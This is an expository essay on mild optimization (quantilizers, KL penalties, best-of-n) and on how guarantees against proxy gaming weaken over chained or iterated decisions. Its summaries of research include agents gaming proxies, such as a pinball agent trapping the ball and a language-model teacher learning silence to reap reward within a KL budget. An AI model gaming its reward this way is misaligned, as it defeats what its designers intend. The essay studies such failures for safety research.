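# How many mildly optimized steps can add up to strong optimization

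## What a mildly optimized decision is, and what is promised for one of them

Mild optimization means choosing actions that score better than ordinary ones without searching for the action that scores best. The idea comes from AI safety research, where the worry is that a capable system pursuing an imperfectly specified goal as hard as it can will find an action that satisfies the specification and ruins what its designers wanted. A mild optimizer limits how far it departs from some trusted pattern of behaviour, usually what a person would do or what a model trained to imitate people would do. Researchers have worked out fairly exact guarantees for a single decision of this kind, but real systems make thousands of decisions, and many small departures may add up to a large one.

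### Why anyone would want to optimize less

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The measure is a proxy, a score that stands in for what people want. It can track that goal well over ordinary behaviour and still fail when people select strongly for high scores. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a department that maximizes its publication count. At first the count rises along with research success, but then the staff start flooding journals with variations of the same paper.

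Neth also has a toy case with numbers. Suppose a world contains some happiness x and some beauty y, its true value is x + y, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y be at most 20. Nobody can measure beauty, so the optimizer maximizes x. Start at x = 3 and y = 3, for a value of 6. The budget has some slack, and raising x to about 3.58 lifts the value to 6.58. From there on, every gain in x comes out of y. At x = 4 the value has dropped back to 6, and at the maximum, with x near 4.25 and y at zero, it is 4.25. Moderate pressure on the proxy helped and full pressure did damage. (From a poorer start of x = 2 and y = 2, even the full maximum is a slight improvement, so strong selection on a proxy isn't harmful in every case.)

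El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the error distribution, where the error is the gap between the proxy and the goal. If the probability of very large errors falls off slowly, the highest scores can come mostly from error, and optimizing the proxy can work against the goal.

Neth discusses one obvious remedy, stopping as soon as things get worse, and points out that it only works if somebody notices. True value is hard to observe, which is why people used a proxy in the first place. The rules below don't depend on anyone noticing a decline, but they do need a reference distribution, which is a trusted distribution of actions from which the optimizer may depart only to a limited degree.

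### Three rules for limited choice

Write p(a) for the probability of action a under the reference distribution and U(a) for its proxy score.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of her work, describes the rule as picking a random action from the top n% of the reference distribution, sorted by expected utility. With q for that top fraction, the quantilizer's probabilities are

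Q(a) = p(a)/q for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for the rest,

except that an action sitting right on the threshold gets whatever probability remains. It follows that Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action. This is a likelihood-ratio bound: no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the reference. Setting q = 1 gives pure imitation, and letting q shrink towards zero gives the best-scoring action that the reference would ever take.

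Developers of language models more often use a softer rule. They choose the distribution π that maximizes the average score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence of π from the reference. KL divergence is the average of ln(π(a)/p(a)) over actions drawn from π, in units called nats. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, set out, the problem has an exact solution:

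π(a) = p(a) · exp(U(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A large β keeps the choice close to the reference, and a small β lets the score dominate.

Best-of-n is the simplest of the three to run. It draws n actions from the reference, scores them all, and keeps the top one. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the result from the reference is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, which many papers had stated as the exact value. If the reference gives heads and tails equal chances and heads scores higher, best-of-n approaches certain heads as n grows. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly right when every output is so improbable that n draws will hardly ever repeat one, as is usually the case for long passages of text.

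Best-of-n also satisfies a likelihood-ratio bound. An action can be selected only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most n · p(a). Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Its divergence is smaller, at most 1.40 nats compared with up to 2.30 for the quantilizer, because it spreads its choices over more of the reference distribution.

### How the first two rules are related

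Quantilizers and KL-regularized choice look like different inventions, but they are two ends of one family. The Rényi divergence of order α between a policy π and the reference p is

D_α(π‖p) = 1/(α−1) · ln E[(π(a)/p(a))^(α−1)],

with the average taken over actions from π. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio π(a)/p(a) anywhere.

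The policy that maximizes the average score minus β times D_α depends on α. At α = 1, it is given by the exponential formula above. At α = ∞, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio. For any value of that ratio, the best policy raises the probabilities of the top-scoring actions to that ratio until the probability runs out, and gives the other actions none. This policy is a quantilizer, with q determined by β, the score and the reference.

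The difference between an average and a maximum matters a great deal for rare disasters. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, and a policy follows the reference except that it takes this action with probability m. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most m times ln(1,000,000), or 13.8m. A limit of 0.1 nats therefore allows m = 0.0072, which makes the action about 7,200 times likelier than under the reference. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence of 0.1 nats has q of about 0.9 and can make no action more than 1.11 times likelier.

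Whether a KL-regularized system would use that freedom depends, again, on the tails of the error distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that with light-tailed error, relaxing the KL penalty lets optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. With heavy-tailed error, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the starting model. The paper also measures the tails of existing reward models, the learned scores that developers use to train language models, and finds them consistent with light-tailed error. The heavy-tailed failure is therefore more a possibility for future proxies than a problem identified in the ones tested.

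Intermediate members of the family help somewhat. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a fixed Rényi budget prevents unbounded inflation of the proxy reward where a KL budget can fail to, provided the reward's tails fall off at least as fast as a stretched exponential. This result limits only the proxy reward. Capping every conceivable hidden harm requires the likelihood-ratio bound, at the far end of the family.

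### The guarantee for one quantilized decision

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the proxy leaves out. Nobody has to know what c is. It only has to be zero or positive for every action. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum over actions of Q(a)·c(a), and since Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q,

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's. By the same argument, the expected harm of best-of-n is at most n times the reference's.

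For q = 0.1, the factor is ten. Suppose a person doing the job makes a ruinous choice once in 10,000 decisions, at a cost of $1 million, and otherwise does no harm. The expected harm is then $100 per decision. The 0.1-quantilizer makes a ruinous choice at most once in 1,000 decisions, so its expected harm is at most $1,000 per decision. It reaches that limit only if all the ruinous choices rank in the top tenth by proxy score. If a ruinous choice scored highest, a maximizer would make it every time, and the harm would be $1 million per decision.

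Taylor also showed that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any rule that meets this guarantee for every possible harm. Such a rule can't give any action more than 1/q times its reference probability, because a harm concentrated entirely on that action would then break the guarantee.

The promise is relative, and this is where I think most of the practical doubt belongs.

The promise limits risk only relative to the reference, and most of the practical doubt starts there. If people doing the job cause a disaster one time in ten, and a quantilizer may multiply that risk by up to ten, the promise still allows a disaster every time. MIRI's announcement adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which the next section covers, and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In such settings, large harms and large benefits may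 cancel out in the reference, and a quantilizer can multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

### When the guarantee is worth having

Ryan Carey (2019) made that last point precise in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* He splits true performance into an explicit reward (the proxy) and an implicit reward (everything the designer left out). He uses human demonstrations as the reference distribution and assumes that their average implicit reward is at least −k. The best strategy then depends on how high or low a single action's implicit reward can be.

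If a decision's hidden effect can be terrible but never better than some limit c, quantilizers give the best guarantee. True performance is at least the quantilizer's average proxy score minus k/q minus c(1−q)/q. With c = 0, this is Taylor's result. With q = 0.1, a positive c lowers the guarantee by a further 9c, because hidden benefits in the demonstrations can mask hidden harms that the quantilizer then magnifies.

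If the implicit reward can be very high but never below −c, quantilizing is a poor compromise. Plain optimization guarantees the maximum proxy score minus c, and imitation guarantees the demonstrators' average score minus k. No mixture has a better guarantee than the larger of these two.

If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators did and some other action less often. If the first action does enormous harm and the second brings enough benefit to offset it in the demonstrators' average, that average doesn't change, but the strategy's average can be arbitrarily low. This third case looks uncomfortably realistic for an agent acting in the open world, where ordinary actions have lasting and complicated consequences. Taylor's guarantee fits best where people have reason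 to believe that the proxy overstates performance and seldom understates it.

Carey then tried the method on three modified video-game and robotics tasks. In Mountain Car-RR, the real aim is to get a car over a hill quickly, and the proxy is how far right the car is. In Hopper-RR, a one-legged simulated robot should stay up and move forward, and the proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball-RR, the proxy is the game score, and the designer doesn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. People supplied 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the hopper and 380 for pinball. Carey ranked them by proxy score and trained networks to imitate only the top fraction, with q as low as 0.01.

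The pure optimizers gamed all three proxies. The car sat on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers got better true scores than the optimizers every time, but only the hopper with q = 0.01 clearly beat simple imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so the pattern of successes doesn't follow the theorems. Carey points out that his quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal distribution. The experiments are decent evidence that limiting optimization avoids gross gaming of a proxy, and weak evidence that it works better than imitating people.

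In these experiments, an "action" was a policy for a whole episode. Carey ranked complete runs of the game and did not quantilize each joystick movement separately. The designer chooses what counts as one decision, and the guarantee applies to that unit.

### How much choosing a quantilizer does

We can also measure the strength of one mild decision by counting the bits of choice it contains. A fixed procedure that anyone can rerun can produce a long list of random samples from the reference distribution. The first 1/q or so entries probably include one from the top fraction q. A maximizer that can only name an entry on the list can pick that one, using about log2(1/q) bits. So a maximizer with that much output, plus a small constant, does at least as well on the proxy as the quantilizer. The log2(1/q) term is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 20 bits for q of one in a million.

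The converse needs an assumption about the reference distribution. Suppose any strategy that takes n bits to describe has a probability of roughly 2^−n, as it does when the distribution consists of random computer programs in a suitable encoding. Then a quantilizer with q slightly below the probability of the best n-bit strategy must pick that strategy or one that scores at least as well. Under this assumption, a quantilizer and a maximizer with a short output are equally strong for practical purposes.

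This argument gives anyone who distrusts a superhuman maximizer that can send only 20 bits a reason to distrust a one-in-a-million quantilizer over random programs. It has less force when the reference is human behaviour, because the 20 bits then select among things a person might have done, and a short program for something no person would do may have a probability far below 2^−n. The safety comes from the reference, and the bits measure how strongly the rule selects from it.

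Even a single quantilized decision involves a trade-off between safety and power. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the generative model beneath it to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it needs a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. The simplest implementation has to draw about 1/q samples to find a good one, so when q is one in a million, a single choice takes about a million samples. LessWrong's reference entry, *Quantilization*, accordingly treats the quantilizer as a theoretical tool more than a practical design.

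Chaining decisions seems to avoid the need for so many samples. A hundred decisions at q = 0.1 take about a thousand samples in all. If each one lands in its own top tenth, together they pick out a sequence that the reference would produce with a probability of one in 10^100, which is far too rare to find by sampling whole plans. This raises the question of whether a chain of mild decisions can achieve as much as direct maximization over whole plans, or whether a hundred locally good choices add up to something much less impressive. It also raises a question of safety, because a factor of ten that seemed tolerable for one decision may hold for the whole chain or may, at worst, multiply with every decision.

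## Many decisions, each kept close to the same reference

In the worst case, the factor multiplies with every decision. Let a quantilizer make n decisions in a row, and write h for everything that happened before a given decision. Each decision satisfies Q(a|h) ≤ p(a|h)/q. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so

Q(sequence) ≤ (1/q)^n · p(sequence).

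If the surroundings respond to each action, their responses have the same probabilities on both sides of the inequality and cancel. The same inequality holds for any set of sequences, so the expected harm of the whole run is at most (1/q)^n times that of the reference. With q = 0.1 and n = 10, that factor is ten billion.

This bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions. Suppose a factory's buyer places ten orders, each time picking at random among ten suppliers. One supplier is always the cheapest, but it can fill only nine orders. If all ten go to it, the factory stops and loses $100 million. The random buyer makes all ten picks this way once in 10^10 runs, so the expected loss is one cent. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks suppliers by price picks the cheapest every time, so it is certain to lose the $100 million, which is 10^10 times the random buyer's expected loss. This multiplication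 of expected loss over repeated decisions is one reason MIRI warns about repeated games.

### Harm that adds up and harm that needs a combination

The factory's loss is a joint harm, which arises only from a particular combination of decisions. Separable harm is the sum of the harms each decision does by itself, such as a faulty part in an order. If the reference's expected separable harm is at most c for any one decision, whatever came before it, then n quantilized decisions do at most n·c/q of expected separable harm, a bound that grows linearly with n. With c = $100 and q = 0.1, a thousand quantilized decisions do at most $1 million of expected harm, compared with at most $100,000 if the person makes them.

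The straight-line bound depends on the words "whatever came before it". An order that uses up the month's cash can make the next order risky even when an ordinary buyer places it. Early choices can thus lead to situations where the reference itself does harm, and the bound then no longer follows.

Many real harms lie between the two extremes. If decisions are independent and a harm depends on k of them, its probability can rise by a factor of at most (1/q)^k, however many other decisions there are. At q = 0.1, a harm that needs two particular choices can become up to 100 times more likely, and one that needs five can become up to 100,000 times more likely.

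A designer can avoid the multiplication by ranking whole plans, as Carey did with complete runs of a game. If a quantilizer samples from the top tenth of all ten-order plans, no plan becomes more than ten times more likely, and the factory stops at most once in 10^9 runs. This factor stays at 1/q however long the plan is.

Limiting the selection of whole plans, rather than of each step, reduces the gain in score. Suppose that each decision's score is independent and normally distributed under the reference, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a plan's score is the sum. Choosing from the top tenth at every step gains 1.75 per step on average, or 17.5 over ten steps. The total score of a plan has a standard deviation of only √10, about 3.16, so choosing from the top tenth of plans gains about 5.5. The gain grows with n for step-by-step choice but only with √n for whole-plan choice. A designer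 could instead choose step by step and keep the total factor at ten by giving each of the ten steps a factor of 10^(1/10), or q = 0.79. Each decision may then rule out only the worst fifth of the options, though tighter accounting can sometimes allow more.

### Adding up the divergence

The KL divergence of a whole run from the reference equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. This chain rule holds because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log-ratio for a whole run is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps. Averaging these log-ratios over runs of the policy gives the divergences.

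Twenty chained best-of-10 choices, among outputs so varied that draws hardly ever repeat, give a total divergence of about 28 nats (1.40 nats each) and take 200 samples. For a single best-of-N choice to reach 28 nats, ln N − (N−1)/N must equal 28, which makes N about 4 × 10^12, or about twenty billion times as many samples.

The two procedures have the same average log-ratio, but they are still not equally safe. The single choice can make an output at most 4 × 10^12 times more likely, while the chain can make some sequences up to 10^20 times more likely.

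The saving also requires that someone can score each step on its own. A thief opening a lock with twenty ten-digit dials needs at most 200 tries if each dial clicks at the right digit, but may need 10^20 if the only feedback is whether the lock opens. Many tasks lie in between, because people can judge a partial result, but not well. A score for immediate gain can also mislead, as when a chess player takes a pawn and loses the game, so a step's score has to estimate how well the rest will go after that step. With accurate estimates, a chain of mild choices can come close to direct maximization of the proxy, but with poor ones it may raise the proxy very little and still end up far from the reference.

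### Limiting the states that a policy reaches

Most real decisions change the situation for later decisions. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

Quantilal control applies the likelihood-ratio bound to states instead of single actions. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later times discounted, and let Z_ref(s) be the reference's share. The designer knows the reward but not some hidden penalty, which is never negative and averages at most 1 over the states that the reference visits. In the worst case, the entire penalty sits on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor. The best policy against this worst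 case maximizes

average reward − η · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_ref(s),

where η sets how heavily hidden harm counts. If the reference spends 1% of its time in some state and the policy spends 5%, the hidden penalty from that state can rise fivefold. This factor takes account of everything the policy did on its way there, so it can't multiply unnoticed from step to step.

The resulting policy no longer just samples from the top fraction of actions at each step, because no policy can produce certain distributions over states. It generally has to be random, unlike an ordinary optimal policy, but it can depend on the current state alone if the discount is the same at every step. If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can find the policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

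The guarantee assumes cost independence, meaning that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the states visited, and that each state's penalty is the same however the agent got there. Harm caused by a combination of choices meets this assumption only if the state records whatever makes the combination harmful. In the factory example, a running count of orders sent to the cheapest supplier would be enough. If nobody knows in advance which combination is dangerous, the state has to record all ten choices, and there are 10^10 possible records.

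A different multi-step version deals with reward signals that are wrong in a few states. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. If the robot can stay in any state it chooses, it can pick at random among the states with observed reward above a threshold δ. For longer tasks, picking at random among high-scoring policies isn't enough, because many different policies might all collect their reward in the shower.

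Everitt and colleagues therefore define an agent that first looks for separate groups of states, each with a policy that collects an average observed reward of at least δ, spread evenly enough over the group's states. The agent then picks a state at random from all the groups and follows the policy for that state's group. If the groups contain N states and at most k of them are corrupt, the long-run average true reward is at least δ(1 − k/N), on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.8, N = 20 and k = 1, this is 0.76. But if the agent has to spend most of its time travelling between rewarding states, its average reward is low, and δ may have to be close to zero. With δ = 0.1, the guarantee is below 0.1.

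The simpler agent was tested on a small grid with one corrupt tile. With four genuine reward tiles, an ordinary learning agent got an average true reward of 0.009, while quantilizing agents got between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one genuine tile, the quantilizing agents got between 0.05 and 0.38. Random choice helps mostly when good sources of reward outnumber bad ones. The general agent remains theoretical because it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

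### Why small changes in action can lead far away

Suppose a reference policy moves up or down one unit at each step with equal probability, and another policy moves up with probability 0.55. The divergence at each step is only 0.005 nats. After 10,000 steps, the second policy is on average 1,000 units higher than the reference, which is ten times the standard deviation of the reference's position. The total divergence is 50 nats, but someone monitoring only the average divergence per step would see almost no difference.

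Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show the same effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy gives some weight to spending less on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can stay close to the reference in its action probabilities, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee a lower limit on the change in true reward.

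Their alternative is to penalize changes in the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action:

μ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) · E[Σ_t γ^t · 1(s_t = s and a_t = a)].

Here γ is the discount factor, and the indicator 1(·) equals one when the policy is in state s and takes action a at time t. A policy's discounted return is its average reward under this distribution.

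Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy. Scale both so that they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one there. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with a standard deviation of √(1−r²). Chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of μ_π/μ_ref − 1 over what the new policy visits. A policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² of that quantity's standard deviations. If G is the gain in the proxy, the error accounts for at most √((1−r²)χ²) of it, and

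gain in true reward ≥ (G − √((1−r²)χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1.25, the true gain is at least 0.41 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain comes with χ² = 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference. The theorem covers only policies that keep to states and actions the reference sometimes reaches.

Chi-squared penalizes very unlikely behaviour much more heavily than KL does, because it averages the ratio itself rather than its logarithm. It corresponds to α = 2 in the Rényi family, since D_2 = ln(1 + χ²). In the earlier example of an action with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, a KL limit of 0.1 nats allows the action to become about 12,000 times more likely (the earlier figure of 7,200 came from a rougher bound), while a chi-squared limit of 0.1 allows only about 320 times.

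The experiments cover five tasks. In the traffic task, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true aim is short commutes. A policy that maximizes speed makes autonomous cars block the on-ramps. In the pandemic task, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdown decisions. In a small gridworld, a robot earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

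| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | none |

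Optimizing the proxy with no penalty did badly in every case. A penalty on actions avoided disaster but did not clearly improve on the reference for glucose or the pandemic. The chatbot gives a single reply to each prompt, so penalizing its actions is equivalent to penalizing its occupancy measure, and the comparison there covers only KL and chi-squared. Penalties on actions and on occupancy measure would differ for a language model that holds long conversations or uses tools.

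The case for penalizing occupancy looks stronger than the case for chi-squared. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states visited. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty on states alone reached only −2.18, hardly better than the reference. The researchers chose each penalty strength by looking at true reward, which a designer with only a proxy couldn't do. Nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence directly in tasks of this size, so they trained a second network to estimate it.

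Two later papers take up these weaknesses. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. In the scaled units above, the gain in that worst case is

r·G − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − G²).

For r = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1.25, this bound is 0.5, compared with 0.41 for the earlier bound. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments. The guarantee still covers only states that the reference visits, because nothing constrains the true reward in other states.

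Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, object that keeping a policy near a safe reference also restricts real improvement. Before an agent learns from new experience, their method forecasts the policies that would result with and without it, scores both using the agent's current estimate of reward, and rejects the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the results were comparable to training on the true reward. Instead of a safe policy, the method requires a starting set of experience free of reward hacking.

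### When the reference is itself a prediction

All of these bounds assume that the reference is trustworthy. For a language model, the reference is usually another model, trained to predict what people would write. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that limiting KL divergence from such a model may do little to restrain a capable agent.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Suppose people never press a certain button, and an imitator trained on them presses it 1% of the time. Training has gone well, since the divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But the agent also presses the button 1% of the time, which people never do, so its divergence from the people is infinite.

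The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable way the demonstrator might behave, gives each an initial weight of 2^−(length of its program), and updates the weights on what it observes. If an event E has never happened, then for every program the imitator considers, there is another that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues high reward. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the new program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Data from before E cannot change their relative weights, because both programs make the same predictions until then.

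When E happens, the imitator therefore still assigns a probability of at least roughly 2^−Δ to the reward-seeking policy. An agent can adopt that policy with a KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits. By the chain rule, this total covers the rest of the agent's life, however long that is, because once the agent has switched, the imitator learns to predict the new behavior and each further step adds almost no divergence. Δ is the combined length of the shortest programs for the utility function, for recognizing E, and for one number used in the search, plus a constant for the search itself.

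More training data helps very little. It can only raise the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen, and the paper proves that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The paper compares the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

How much this matters depends on the size of Δ. The 28 nats from twenty best-of-10 choices come to about 40 bits, or five characters of ordinary text. That is hardly enough to specify a search program written from scratch. The theorem gives an upper limit on the budget the switch needs, so it doesn't prove that every tight budget fails. It implies that a budget can't safely grow in proportion to the agent's lifetime or its training data. The same reasoning applies to quantilizers over whole policies, since a q below 2^−Δ can leave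 only policies that score at least as well as the reward-seeking one.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a low-KL switch of this kind in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy of the model played a student, and they trained an agent to play the teacher. A separate program rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Every conversation was 256 tokens (word fragments) long, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats relative to the original model.

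With 20 nats of divergence allowed, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and the teacher's silence leaves room for many replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added very little. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same with moderate success. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing in even that share of real training conversations. If they are right, the teacher was further from human behaviour than its measured distance from the model implied.

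They also varied the length of the conversations while keeping the total budget the same, so longer conversations had less divergence per token. Silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones when the total budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. This is good evidence for limiting the total divergence rather than the average per token. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

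The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian reasoner, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The researchers also did only three training runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. The runs do show that an optimizer can find a simple, nonhuman pattern to which the imitator gives a little probability, and stay in it while being penalized only once for the switch.

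The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator. If the true model was among the original candidates, the set can be made large enough to include it with any desired probability below one.

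Requests for help become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But the exact method needs an impossible amount of computation, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe could happen, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

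## When each step starts from the result of the last

All the bounds so far compare every decision with the same original distribution, but in many processes the reference changes at each step. For example, a developer might train a model to imitate the best tenth of its own outputs, then repeat this with each new model. Each model differs only mildly from the one before it, but nothing limits how far the last can be from the first.

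### Repeating the same selection

Quantilize a reference distribution p with fraction q, then quantilize the result with the same q and the same proxy. After the first round, only the top q of p has any probability, and its actions keep their relative proportions. The top q of what remains is therefore the top q² of p. After K rounds,

p_K(a) = p(a)/q^K for actions in the top q^K of p, and 0 for the rest.

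K successive quantilizations with fraction q are equivalent to one with fraction q^K. Six rounds at q = 0.1 select the top millionth of the original distribution, and twenty rounds at q = 0.5 select almost the same fraction. Best-of-n compounds in the same way. The best of n draws from a best-of-n policy is the best of n² draws from the original, so K rounds are equivalent to taking the best of n^K draws.

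After K rounds, the likelihood-ratio bound is 1/q^K. A chain of n decisions with a fixed reference had a similar factor, (1/q)^n, but it applied to whole sequences, and separable harm grew only in proportion to n. With a moving reference, the full factor can apply to a single decision. For example, the person who makes a ruinous $1 million choice once in 10,000 decisions causes an expected harm of $100 per decision. If the ruinous choices have the highest proxy scores, only they remain after four rounds at q = 0.1, and the expected harm rises to $1 million per decision, the same as for a maximizer.

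KL-regularized choice compounds through its exponent. Each step multiplies every probability by exp(U(a)/β) and rescales, so K steps give

p_K(a) = p(a) · exp(K · U(a)/β) / Z_K.

K steps with penalty β, each starting from the result of the last, give the same distribution as a single step with the weaker penalty β/K. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, a paper on training image generators, and call the effect accumulated tilting. As K grows, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose one output in a million scores 1, all others score 0, and β = 1. Each step multiplies the odds of the high-scoring output by e, about 2.72. The policy produces it 55% of the time after 14 steps and 99.8% after 20.

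The derivation assumes that the score stays the same in every round and that each round reaches its exact optimum. The best actions must also have some probability at the start. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. Developers often update the reference gradually, for instance by averaging the new model's parameters into the old one's. This makes the formula inexact, and the tilt builds up more slowly.

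### How small divergences end far away

Suppose scores under the reference follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A KL-regularized step then raises the mean by 1/β without changing the spread. Two such distributions whose means differ by d have a KL divergence of d²/2, so a step of 0.01 nats raises the mean by √0.02, or about 0.14. A hundred of these steps raise it by 14.1 standard deviations. The divergences of the steps sum to 1 nat, but the last distribution is 100 nats from the first. Half of its outputs score above a level that the reference would reach about once in 10^45 draws.

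In general, K equal steps in one direction produce K² times the divergence of one step, measured from the original distribution. The chain rule from the previous section doesn't prevent this, because it adds up the divergences of decisions within a run, each compared with the same original. The log-ratio between the last distribution and the first is the sum of the steps' log-ratios. But the total divergence averages all of these log-ratios over the last distribution, while each step's own divergence averages its log-ratio over the distribution that step produces. The first step's log-ratio averages 0.01 nats over the outputs of the first step and 1.99 nats over the outputs of the hundredth.

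The hundred steps add up because an unchanging proxy keeps them all going in the same direction. If each step went up or down at random, they would end only 1 nat from the start on average.

A cap on likelihood ratios is safer when each step builds on the last, because K steps with a cap of 1/q each can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 1/q^K. Limits on KL divergence give no such bound. Two steps of 0.01 nats each can end arbitrarily far from the original distribution in KL divergence if that distribution gives some action a small enough probability.

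### Moving the reference on purpose

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward, and its designers have used moving references for a long time. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced a well-known version in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. Their problem was that data from the current policy predict the performance of a new policy well only if the two behave similarly. They proved that

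J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · D, with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

J is the policy's actual return, and L is an estimate of it based on the states the old policy visits. D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, ε is the most by which one action can be better or worse than the old policy's average, and γ is the discount factor. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals the old return, so a step that maximizes the right-hand side can't lower the actual return.

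With γ = 0.99, C is about 39,600 times ε, which would make the steps tiny. The practical algorithm drops the penalty and limits the average divergence of each step to 0.01 nats. Schulman and colleagues ran it for 200 steps on simulated robots and for 500 on Atari games. The robots started from untrained networks and learned to swim, hop and walk. In Pong, random play scores −20.4, and the trained policy scored 20.9. If a policy with a constant spread took 200 steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction, it would end 400 nats from where it started. Real runs change direction and spread, so this figure illustrates what the limit permits rather than how far the trained policies moved.

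The trust region is meant to keep each estimate reliable, not to keep these policies near an untrained network. The guarantee applies to whatever reward the designer supplies, so if that reward is a proxy, the theorem ensures only that the proxy won't fall.

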